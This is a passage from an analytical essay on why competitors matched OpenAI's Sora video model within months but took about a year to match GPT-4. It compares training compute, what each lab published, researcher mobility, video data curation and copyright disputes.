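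Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the parameter term alone gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is at least ten times the compute Meta used for Movie Gen, which it presented less than three months later.

By the end of 2024, however, matching GPT-4 had become much cheaper. That December, DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the upper figure for Movie Gen. DeepSeek estimated that the training cost about $5.6 million.

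| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's speculative estimate |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's figure |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | active parameters and tokens |
| Sora (preview) | 1.1 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Factorial Funds' extrapolation |
| Sora Turbo | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's range |
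| Movie Gen | 1.2 to 3.2 × 10²⁴ | operation count |
| Step-Video-T2V | at most 2 × 10²⁴ | operation count |
| Seaweed-7B | about 9 × 10²³ | chip-hours |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | about 1.4 × 10²³ | chip-hours, without the image model |
| Cosmos | about 3 × 10²⁵ | chip-hours |

The training compute needed to match a capability depends on when a rival does it. Meta could match Sora within eight months using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less. No company is known to have matched GPT-4 with so little compute in its first eight months, although DeepSeek trained a model of that class with about the same amount 21 months after GPT-4's release. Early followers therefore needed less training compute for video models than for language models, and they determine the catch-up lag.

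### How much time cheaper training saves

Training compute affects the lag because a company has only so many chips. The following times are for a company with 1,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, except for Seaweed-7B, where ByteDance reported 38%:

- GPT-4: about 19 months
- Movie Gen, using the upper figure: about three months
- Seaweed-7B: about four weeks

A startup with that many chips could have seen the Sora preview in February 2024 and finished training a comparable model by June, if its data and code were already prepared. It could not have matched GPT-4 that quickly, because training a model of that size in four months would have taken about 4,800 H100s, or about three times as many of the older A100s.

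Lower compute requirements help explain why so many companies could follow Sora, but not why the first company to match GPT-4 took so long. Google had some of the largest data centres in the world in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for its delay.

### Serving users costs more for video

Besides the one-time cost of training a model, a company pays to run it every time somebody uses it. According to the Seaweed paper, generating video often costs orders of magnitude more than generating text, images or audio.

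Factorial Funds estimated that a one-minute Sora clip takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate. Under its assumptions about GPT-4's size, generating 1,000 tokens of text, or a page or two, takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the clip needs about 800 times as much compute. The two outputs aren't equivalent, but a user may well ask for either in a single request.

At these rates, an H100 running at peak speed produces about five minutes of Sora video an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a minute of video would cost 40 cents, or 80 cents at 50% utilisation. Factorial Funds calculated that generating videos would use more compute in total than training the model after 15 to 38 million minutes of video. People upload 17 million minutes to TikTok every day, by its count.

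Later open models are cheaper to run, partly because they make shorter clips. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) generated videos with six of them on H100s. LTX2.3 took about 30 seconds per video on a single chip, while Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 took about five minutes. At the same $2 an hour, each video would cost about 2 to 17 cents.

The computation needed to generate a clip rises steeply with its length and resolution. *Measured from the feed* (2026) projects the energy demand of AI video using a model in which generation time rises with the square of the number of tokens, so a clip twice as long takes about four times as long to make.

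Developers have found ways to reduce the compute needed to generate a video. ByteDance trained a faster version of Seaweed that runs the network eight times per video. In one representative evaluation, it won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the original. StepFun reported that Step-Video-T2V produced comparable quality with as few as a tenth of the steps.

High serving costs limit how many people a rival can serve and at what price, but they do little to stop it from demonstrating a capability. A hundred demonstration clips at 17 cents each cost $17. This is one reason why many developers may be able to make good video while few can afford to offer it widely. Most of the video lags are measured from demonstrations, so they leave out the cost of serving users.

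### Experiments and staff

All these figures cover only the final training run, which is a serious objection to them. They leave out what a developer spends beforehand on researchers, failed ideas and small test models.

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show how large the omitted part can be. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to figures it showed investors, which Epoch AI adjusted. The most expensive final run in the period was probably GPT-4.5's. It cost about $1.2 billion if all of Epoch AI's inputs are at the top of their ranges (100,000 H100s for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour). Sora Turbo and GPT-4o would add roughly $200 million at the top of their ranges, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. So most of the $5 billion went on experiments and other models.

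The gap can also change over time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing had risen to about $9 billion for 2025.

Developers also have to cut, filter and caption the training clips, which takes compute that the operation count for Movie Gen leaves out. ByteDance built a system that could process more than 500,000 hours of footage a day. It also trained a small captioning model to imitate a large one, because captioning millions of clips with the large one would have taken too much compute. Meta captioned its whole training set with language models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

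Because of these omissions, the table understates the compute used to develop every model. They don't necessarily change the ratio between video and language, because both kinds of developer run experiments. The ratio changes if one group of followers can skip more experiments than the other. A company that knows which design worked can avoid most of the failed experiments, so the compute needed to catch up also depends on how much the first mover publishes.

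### R1 was cheap too

The o1 case is stronger evidence against the premise. If rivals caught up with Sora quickly because video models needed less training compute than language models, they should have taken a long time to match o1, but they did not.

But o1's extra abilities probably took little compute to add as well. Epoch AI assumes that the additional training for each of OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train its base model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. Given Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, that would be between 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

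In 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1, mostly by reinforcement learning, at about $294,000. That is about 5% of what it had spent on training V3, which is near the bottom of the percentage range, and not much more than the $200,000 for Open-Sora 2.0. Both projects started from a capable existing model, and neither budget includes the cost of training that model.

So the relevant quantity is the extra compute a rival needs on top of what it already has. On that measure the three cases fit together much better:

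- **GPT-4:** rivals had no model close to it in March 2023, and had to train a new one almost from the beginning.
- **Sora:** rivals had image models and earlier video models, and a complete new video model was within reach of a company with 1,000 chips.
- **o1:** several rivals already had language models of about GPT-4's quality by September 2024. DeepSeek finished V3 only weeks before it released R1.

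This version of the premise accounts for both fast cases, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because nobody can tell whether a rival already has most of what it needs until someone has worked out what is missing. In September 2024 DeepSeek could afford the training that produced R1, but no published recipe described exactly how to do it.

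## The published method for video and the withheld methods for language

The second premise, that the method for video was public while the methods for language were secret, is correct about video. By December 2023, published papers described every main part of Sora's design. The claim about language needs qualifying, because GPT-4's basic design was public too, and OpenAI withheld much the same details about GPT-4 as about Sora. The o1 case is a bigger problem for the premise, since rivals caught up in about four months without a published method.

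### How a video diffusion transformer works

By January 2025 the designs of large video models were converging, according to *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, a review by a researcher at Nvidia. Most developers now follow roughly the same steps. The figures below come mostly from Meta's *Movie Gen*.

The developer first trains an autoencoder, which uses one network to compress a clip and another to restore it. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues ran a diffusion model on compressed images instead of pixels. This saves a lot of computation, because most of the data in an image describes fine detail that people hardly notice. Meta's autoencoder shrinks a clip eightfold each in time, height and width. A clip of 256 frames at 768 by 768 pixels becomes a block of 32 by 96 by 96 positions with 16 numbers at each, about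 a hundredth of the original data.

The developer then cuts this block into space-time patches, which work like tokens in a language model. Each of Meta's patches covers 2 × 2 positions in one compressed frame, so the longest clips become 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens.

Next, a transformer learns to remove noise from the patches. In the older version of this training, noise prediction, the developer mixes a compressed clip z with random noise ε:

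z_t = √a_t × z + √(1 − a_t) × ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean clip) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as the step t rises. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate, θ stands for its parameters, c is the text prompt in numerical form, and ‖…‖² means the sum of the squared errors. The average is over many clips, noise samples and steps.

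Meta, Tencent and Alibaba all use a newer version called flow matching, which other researchers published in 2022. In this version t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip), and the mixture moves between them in a straight line:

z_t = t × z + (1 − t) × ε

The network predicts the velocity, meaning the direction and speed of travel from noise to clip, which is z − ε:

loss = average of ‖u_θ(z_t, t, c) − (z − ε)‖²

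where u_θ is the predicted velocity. For example, suppose that one number in the compressed clip should be 3 and its noise value is −1. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving from 0 at a velocity of 4 for the remaining 0.75 gives 3, the right value.

When generating a video, the network has no clean clip to refer to, and many different clips could correspond to the same noise, so it moves a small distance, makes a new estimate and repeats. Meta uses 50 of these steps, and then the autoencoder turns the result into frames.

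A text encoder, which is a language network, turns the prompt into numbers. In many models each patch draws on these numbers through cross-attention, a mechanism that Rombach and colleagues had already built into their image model.

Captions matter because the text that accompanies a video on the web is often too short to describe it. In October 2023, Betker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training the image generator DALL-E 3 on long captions written by another model made it follow prompts better. Meta's captions average 100 words, but most users type fewer than ten, so Meta has a language model expand each prompt into the style of the captions.

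Developers usually train on still images before they add video. Images take less computation, and far more of them come with usable text. Meta tried training on images and video together from the start, and the results were significantly worse for the same number of chip-hours. After the image stage, developers move from low resolution to high.

Finally, they fine-tune the model on a small set of selected clips. At Meta, people chose clips with good lighting and clear motion, trimmed them to the best few seconds and corrected the captions. Meta trained several versions on different selections and averaged their parameters to get the final model.

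### What was public before February 2024

Until 2022 nearly all diffusion models used a U-Net, a network of filters that scan small areas of an image. In September of that year, *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a transformer called U-ViT, which treats the noisy image patches, the prompt and the step number as tokens. Three months later, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, which stays closer to the standard transformer design.

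The two designs made still images of almost equal quality. On a common test with 256-by-256-pixel images, U-ViT scored 2.29 and the diffusion transformer 2.27, where a lower score means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. Both teams released their code and used the free autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an open image model based on the work of Rombach and colleagues, so neither had to build its own.

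Peebles and Xie's more useful result for later video developers was that models doing more computation per image consistently made better images. They used the same training settings at every size and saw none of the sudden jumps in loss that often disrupt transformer training. However, their largest model was tiny by later standards, so nobody could be sure that the pattern would hold for video.

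*Photorealistic Video Generation with Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied the transformer to video. Its model, W.A.L.T, came from Stanford and Google in December 2023, two months before the Sora preview. W.A.L.T treats an image as a one-frame video, so a single network can train on both. To save computation, it compares patches only within limited windows of space and time. The samples lasted 3.6 seconds at eight frames per second, compared with about a minute for Sora's longest clips.

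| Part of the method | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from compressed images | Rombach and colleagues | December 2021 |
| Transformer in place of the U-Net (U-ViT) | Bao and colleagues | September 2022 |
| Diffusion transformer | Peebles and Xie | December 2022 |
| Training on detailed machine-written captions | Betker and colleagues | October 2023 |
| Transformer trained on images and video together (W.A.L.T) | Gupta and colleagues | December 2023 |

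### What OpenAI's report on Sora added

OpenAI cited all of these five papers except U-ViT in its report on Sora. Its own additions were fairly modest. It applied the captioning technique to video and trained on clips in their original shapes instead of cropping them to squares. In OpenAI's comparison of the two approaches, the model trained on squares sometimes left part of the subject out of the frame.

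The report also includes samples from three stages of training, which improve markedly with more compute. These samples were probably the most useful part for a rival deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a larger model.

A rival could learn from the report what kind of model to build, but could not have rebuilt Sora from it. Besides the model's size, OpenAI left out the amount of compression, the patch size, the training schedule, what data it used and how it filtered that data.

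### How later reports filled the gaps

In October 2024, Meta published much of what OpenAI had withheld. Tencent did the same in December 2024 with *HunyuanVideo* (2024), as did Alibaba in March 2025 with *Wan* (2025).

| | Movie Gen | HunyuanVideo | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13 billion | 14 billion |
| Compression in time, height and width | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 8, 8 | 4, 8, 8 |
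| Clips for fine-tuning | small set chosen by people | about 1 million, chosen by people | millions, chosen mostly by classifiers |
| Weights released with the report | no | yes | yes |

Much of this material is practical know-how that research papers tend to omit, such as how to choose training clips. Alibaba found that AI-generated images could significantly degrade a model even when they made up fewer than 10% of the images in a dataset, so it trained a classifier to remove them. Its first round of filters, which also screened out blur, watermarks and excessive text, removed about half of the initial data. Alibaba then sorted the videos by quality of motion. It used fewer interviews and chat videos, which look good but have little motion, and removed shaky amateur footage.

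Meta removed the opening seconds of many videos because they often contain unsteady camera movement or transition effects. It also grouped clips by subject and sampled less heavily from the large groups, so a subject with 100 times as many clips supplied only ten times as many training examples. Tencent tested its filters by training a small version of HunyuanVideo and checking whether the results improved.

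Keeping the training stable takes similar know-how. Long, high-resolution clips use so much memory that Alibaba could fit only a few on its chips at once, which made the training unstable. Alibaba solved this by starting with small images. Meta's autoencoder at first produced bright spots in the frames because it was storing information in a few extreme values. Meta added a penalty to the loss to stop this. When Tencent fine-tuned its image model at 512 pixels, the model became much worse at 256 pixels, so Tencent trained on both sizes together.

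A team can lose weeks on any of these problems, and a published solution saves the next team that time. Tencent also reported that simply making everything larger was inefficient. It trained image models of seven sizes to find the best balance between parameters and data, and said its scaling strategy cut compute by up to a factor of five.

But these reports cannot explain the four-month lag, because the first followers had all shown their models by June 2024, four months before the first report appeared. They had only the older papers, OpenAI's outline and whatever they had learned from their own work. The reports can help explain how good open-weight video models spread from late 2024.

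It is also hard to check how much the early followers relied on the published design. Bill Peebles of OpenAI told Sequoia Capital in an interview that most competing models in the United States and China were diffusion transformers. He was well placed to know, but he also invented the design. Runway published no technical details that would confirm this for Gen-3.

### What was secret about GPT-4

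OpenAI used to publish far more about its language models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change. GPT-3 came with a long research paper in 2020, GPT-4 with a report that omitted the most important technical details, and the GPT-5 models with scattered system cards, launch posts and product pages. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a new model is better because of a new technique, a larger budget or better data, so rivals don't know which of these to copy.

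Still, the general method behind GPT-4 was no more secret than the one behind Sora. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and described its training data, and OpenAI had also published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. By March 2023, Google and Meta had both trained their own large language models.

The secrets were in the scale, the data and the engineering. The GPT-4 report offers a glimpse of the engineering in its formula for predicting the model's loss:

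L(C) = a × C^b + c

L is the loss after training with compute C. OpenAI found the constants a, b and c by training much smaller models. The constant b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes.

OpenAI needed accurate predictions because trying many different settings on a model the size of GPT-4 is too expensive. A rival that knew the formula for these predictions still had to develop a training system reliable enough to make them accurate.

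According to the GPT-4 technical report, the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its exam results therefore came mainly from pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and a rival could not match them by fine-tuning a weaker model.

| What OpenAI disclosed at launch | Sora | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
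| General design | diffusion transformer | transformer | language model that reasons before answering |
| Training method, in outline | removing noise, with detailed captions | predicting text, then human feedback | reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
| Size and training compute | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Training data | withheld | public and licensed sources, no details | withheld |
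| Outputs that rivals could study | selected clips | answers from the public product | answers and summaries, without the raw reasoning |

OpenAI was only slightly more open about Sora than about GPT-4. If missing details delayed GPT-4's rivals for a year, similar omissions should have delayed Sora's rivals for more than four months. Differences in publication can explain why video capabilities spread faster only if published video research was already closer to a working product than published language research was to GPT-4. That is plausible but hard to measure, and the step from W.A.L.T's 3.6-second videos to Sora's one-minute videos was substantial.

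### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI named o1's training method but did not explain how it rewarded the model or which problems it used in training. Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's API paid for hidden reasoning they could not read, which *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* criticized.

DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, in a paper that accompanied the weights of R1. Its central idea is to train on problems whose answers a computer can check. The process has four steps:

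1. The model receives a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer, and writes a group of different solutions.
2. A simple program marks each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for its group.
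4. It then adjusts the model to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r_i is the reward for solution i and A_i is its advantage, which determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages it. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems need to be of suitable difficulty.

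DeepSeek first applied this method to the base version of V3, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem, close to o1's 74.4%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, also began to check its own work and try other approaches without being taught to, because doing so led to more correct answers.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 more examples, and ran reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as the version of o1 that OpenAI offered in December.

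The paper also describes two methods that DeepSeek tried without success: rewarding individual steps of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible solutions. Outside researchers had suggested both as explanations of how o1 worked, so reporting the failures also saved other developers time. DeepSeek did not release its training data or its full training code, but the weights and the paper gave other companies much more than OpenAI had.

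### Whether knowing that something works can replace a recipe

DeepSeek, for example, found a method after OpenAI had shown only that one existed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many leading labs had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. In September 2024 they learned from OpenAI's demonstration that it could be done, and that more training of this kind brought better results.

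*Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* reports that before February 2024, researchers generally thought production-ready video models were still far off. After the Sora preview that month, many labs began scaling up their data, compute and models in earnest. The necessary papers had already been available for months, but the preview made companies more confident that a large investment would pay off.

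Knowing that a capability is possible evidently isn't enough for rivals to reproduce it quickly. GPT-4 also showed publicly that a much better language model was possible, and anyone could test it, yet rivals needed about a year to match it.

The difference may be the cost of each attempt, since secrecy would protect a capability better when experiments are more expensive. A company looking for an unpublished method has to try several ideas, most of which will fail. R1's extra training cost only about $294,000, so a well-funded lab could afford many such attempts. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 needs thousands of chips for months, and a mistake can set a company back by most of a year.

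This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the $294,000 leaves out the failed experiments, and DeepSeek has not said how many there were. Second, DeepSeek had published the comparison method described above in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, so it was using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics seven months before o1-preview appeared. The launch may have encouraged DeepSeek to continue and to spend more, without giving it the idea. Nobody outside the company can say how long R1 would have taken if OpenAI had not released o1.

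### How people carried the know-how

Know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs. OpenAI's most important idea for Sora, the diffusion transformer, came from outside the company, as did Peebles, the person who knew it best. He developed it with Saining Xie of New York University while he was a student at Berkeley and an intern at Meta. He then joined OpenAI, where he worked on Sora from his first day. On the day of the preview, he wrote that he and his colleague Tim Brooks had been working on Sora for a year.

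Fan Bao is the lead author of both the U-ViT paper and the paper on Vidu, a video generator from the Chinese company Shengshu that uses the U-ViT design. *Wan* dates Vidu's release to July 2024, five months after the Sora preview. Shengshu had little need of OpenAI's report because it had U-ViT, an alternative to the diffusion transformer, from one of U-ViT's inventors.

Rombach and Blattmann, two of the inventors of latent diffusion, later co-founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. Open-Sora 2.0 started from one of these models. Its developer had never employed the two researchers but could benefit from their experience because Black Forest Labs had released the model's weights.

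Departures from OpenAI seem to have mattered less for the early video lags. Brooks left for Google DeepMind in October 2024, five months after Google presented Veo. In language, Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew firsthand how it had trained GPT-3. But they left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they couldn't take with them what it learned after that, and Anthropic took almost a year to match that model.

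### Whether leading video developers still publish

The published design is still in use. *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of models and finds that nearly all large image and video generators work on compressed data. A company starting work on video now can use the same papers that Sora's first rivals used, as well as the detailed reports that came later.

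The leading companies publish less consistently. Seven companies have models in the top ten of Arena's December 2026 video ranking. Three of them, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance, have published detailed reports on video models, but the reports discussed here date from 2024 and 2025 and presumably describe older models than the ones now in the top ten. Google, another of the seven, launched Veo 2 in December 2024 without publishing any technical details.

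OpenAI also became less specific. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked what distinguished Sora 2 from the first Sora, Peebles credited a long period of basic research but did not name the techniques. He described the results, such as a missed basketball shot now bouncing off the backboard instead of drifting into the hoop.

Open weights partly make up for unpublished methods. Anyone can examine the architecture of MiniMax's H3, for example, whereas the company disclosed no technical details of its 2024 model. But weights do not show how a developer filtered its data, which experiments failed or the order in which it carried out the training.

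Even the most detailed reports leave out the training clips. Alibaba describes its sources only as copyrighted material it held internally and publicly accessible data, so a rival that follows Wan's published method still has to find its own video.

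## Who had the video, and what language models learn from each other

The third premise is that video is so plentiful that a new company can find enough to train on. People often add that Sora's rivals had more video than OpenAI. Kuaishou runs a short-video app, ByteDance owns TikTok and Google owns YouTube, but OpenAI had no video platform when it previewed Sora.

The premise holds up well, but the added claim does not explain the four-month lag, because Luma and Runway had no video platform and still followed Sora about as quickly as Kuaishou did. If anything, data should have helped language capabilities spread faster, because a company can train its language model on a better model's answers.

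### How footage becomes training data

A video platform's archive is not a training set. Most videos contain cuts, added text or long stretches in which nothing moves, and few come with a useful description. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia prepared about 20 million hours of video for its first Cosmos models:

1. **Cutting:** A network estimates how likely each frame is to be part of a transition between shots, and Nvidia cuts the video at those points. Otherwise the model might learn that a kitchen can suddenly turn into a savannah. Nvidia discards clips shorter than two seconds and splits those longer than a minute.
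2. **Filtering:** Classifiers remove static clips, shaky clips, clips with a lot of added text, and unwanted types such as video game footage. Nvidia also drops the 15% of clips with the worst scores for distortion.
3. **Captioning:** A model with 13 billion parameters looks at eight frames from a clip and writes a description, which averages 97 words.
4. **Removing duplicates:** Another network converts each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips have similar lists. Nvidia compares the lists and keeps the copy with the highest resolution. This step removed about 30% of the data.

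The choices made at each step affect the result. Meta used a popular program that looks for sudden changes in colour to find cuts for Movie Gen. In Nvidia's tests on one difficult set of videos, that program found 60% of the cuts, while the network Nvidia chose found 77%.

The last step would be impractical if Nvidia compared every pair among 100 million clips, which would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. Instead, Nvidia first sorts the clips into 10,000 groups and compares only clips in the same group. If the groups are equal in size, that takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, ten thousand times fewer.

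Captioning uses much less computing power than training. Nvidia's engineers made their captioning model about ten times faster, so one H100 could describe 1.96 clips a second. At that rate, 100 million captions take about 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000 at $2 an hour. The real figure is higher because long clips need several captions. By comparison, ByteDance's training run for Seaweed-7B took 665,000 chip-hours. For a new company, building the captioning system is probably harder than running it.

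Developers throw away most of the video they collect. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that only about 4% of clips passed every filter for a later Cosmos model. *LynnReal-Omni* (2026) started with public videos and kept about 0.6% of the data, measured by storage space. Filtering reduced the share of unusable clips in ByteDance's data for *Seaweed-7B* from 42% to 2.9%, according to human checks.

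### How much video the developers used

The table gives the dataset sizes that developers have reported. The two largest Nvidia datasets are those reported for the later Cosmos model above and in *Cosmos 3* (2026). *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes ByteDance's data for an early Seedance model.

| Model | Developer | Reported size of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Gen | Meta | about 100 million clips of 4 to 16 seconds, and about 1 billion images |
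| HunyuanVideo | Tencent | no total for video; billions of images |
| Wan | Alibaba | billions of images and videos combined |
| Seaweed-7B | ByteDance | about 100 million clips, averaging 8 seconds |
| Seedance 1.0 | ByteDance | no total; clips of at most 12 seconds |
| Cosmos, first version | Nvidia | about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Nvidia | about 200 million clips |
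| Cosmos 3 | Nvidia | 348 million clips from 3 billion videos, and 767 million images |

Several of these figures give only an order of magnitude, and Alibaba's combines videos and images. Still, around 100 million short clips seem to have been enough for a competitive model in 2024 and early 2025. Some developers used fewer. The training set in *Goku* (2025) had 36 million clips, 11 million of them public.

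Seaweed's clips add up to about 220,000 hours. Factorial Funds puts uploads to TikTok at about 280,000 hours of video a day. If 4% of that were usable, as with Nvidia's clips, about 20 days of uploads would supply a dataset of Seaweed's size. ByteDance considered its supply more than sufficient and focused on finding the best clips.

But a company can get that much footage without owning a platform. TikTok users upload about 5.6 million hours of video in twenty days. Nvidia, which has no such platform, collected more than three times as much from proprietary datasets and the open internet.

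More footage doesn't always help. For *Kling-Avatar* (2025), a model that animates talking portraits, the developers collected thousands of hours of film clips, speeches, interviews and other material, but kept only hundreds. They found that a smaller set of good clips worked better than a larger, less selective one. This may not hold for a general video model, which has to depict far more than people talking.

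### Where companies without a platform got their video

The public record on the smaller companies is uneven:

- Runway: 404 Media reported in July 2024 that a leaked company spreadsheet listed thousands of YouTube videos and channels, along with pirated films, as training material. The list doesn't prove which of them Runway used for Gen-3.
- Lightricks: the company says it trained its LTX-2 model on footage licensed from Getty Images and Shutterstock, which sell stock pictures and video.
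- MiniMax: Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company in September 2025, alleging that it had used their copyrighted works to build its video service, Hailuo.
- Luma: the company has said little publicly about where its footage came from.

Scraping, or collecting material from websites automatically, is technically easy. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used about 150,000 professionally made clips from YouTube for its experiments with Wan. At 4.6 seconds each, the clips total only about 190 hours. The paper describes the videos as under YouTube's standard licence for non-commercial use, so a company selling a video generator could not rely on the same terms.

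Public research datasets also help, though many are small or have low resolution. The *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several that came from YouTube. One of them, MSR-VTT, has 10,000 clips at 320 by 240 pixels, far too little to train a model like Sora.

OpenAI also had no video platform of its own, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the company had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to obtain text for GPT-4. OpenAI has not said whether it used YouTube footage for Sora.

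It is also unclear how much the platform owners rely on their users' uploads. ByteDance says the videos for Seedance 1.0 came from "public and licensed repositories", without naming TikTok. A company that owns an archive can easily access the files, but may still need permission from users or film studios to train on them.

### Whether platform owners make the best models

Platform owners have led the rankings since at least 2025. In Artificial Analysis's June 2025 text-to-video ranking, ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 was first, and models from Google and Kuaishou took the next four places. OpenAI's Sora had the same score as the fifth-placed model. MiniMax and Pika, which had no platforms, were slightly ahead of Alibaba.

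The Information reported that by August, ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou held the top seven places in the same ranking. Sora was tenth, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha was 22nd and Luma's Ray 1 was 24th. Gen-3 Alpha and Ray 1 dated from 2024, so their positions partly reflect their age.

ByteDance then extended its lead. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reproduces Arena's text-to-video ranking from 8 April 2026, in which the model had 1,450 points and Google's best version of Veo 3.1 had 1,371. A 79-point lead means winning about 61% of votes between the two models. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro had 1,364, so OpenAI, which started without a video platform, was about level with Google, which owns YouTube. In Arena's December ranking, only Google and Kuaishou had models within 50 points of the top.

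A data advantage could explain this pattern, but Google and ByteDance also have large computing budgets and many researchers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each factor contributed.

The first launch dates are a better test of how data affected the catch-up lag. Kuaishou followed Sora after 112 days, and Runway followed 11 days later. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, presented Movie Gen almost four months after Runway's launch. Companies did not need a platform to catch up, though having one may help a company stay ahead.

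### How far the copyright disputes have got

Courts could still make video data scarcer. The most advanced case with direct evidence about training data involves Midjourney, which began as an image generator and also makes video. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a federal magistrate judge approved a procedure on 29 September 2026, which both sides had agreed on, for Midjourney to give its training data to the film studios suing it. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used for versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control.

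The two sides are therefore still exchanging evidence. In August, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal asked the court to reject Midjourney's attempt to narrow their claims, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. They were arguing over whether a Supreme Court ruling on when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement protects a company accused of deliberately encouraging infringement.

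Runway faces a suit about still images. Evox Productions, a car photography company, accuses Runway, Stability AI and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its photos without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

ByteDance negotiated instead. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, sent it a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026 over Seedance and its image model, Seedream. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a deal in August. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, describes it as a memorandum of understanding. ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). Such safeguards can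 stop users from generating a studio's characters, but they don't remove the studio's films from a model's training data.

These disputes came too late to slow the companies that followed Sora in the spring of 2024. If the studios win, later entrants may have to pay for footage that earlier ones took for free. That would favour companies with licences, large archives or enough money to settle.

### What data GPT-4 had that rivals lacked

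Web text was open to everyone. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, offers a free archive of billions of web pages. DeepSeek had no search engine or social network, yet it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Any data advantage GPT-4 had must have come from something other than the amount of web text.

Human feedback is one possible explanation for GPT-4's lead. OpenAI had been collecting people's judgements of its models' answers since before ChatGPT, and these helped make GPT-4 more useful in conversation. But GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, so human feedback can't explain most of its lead on tests.

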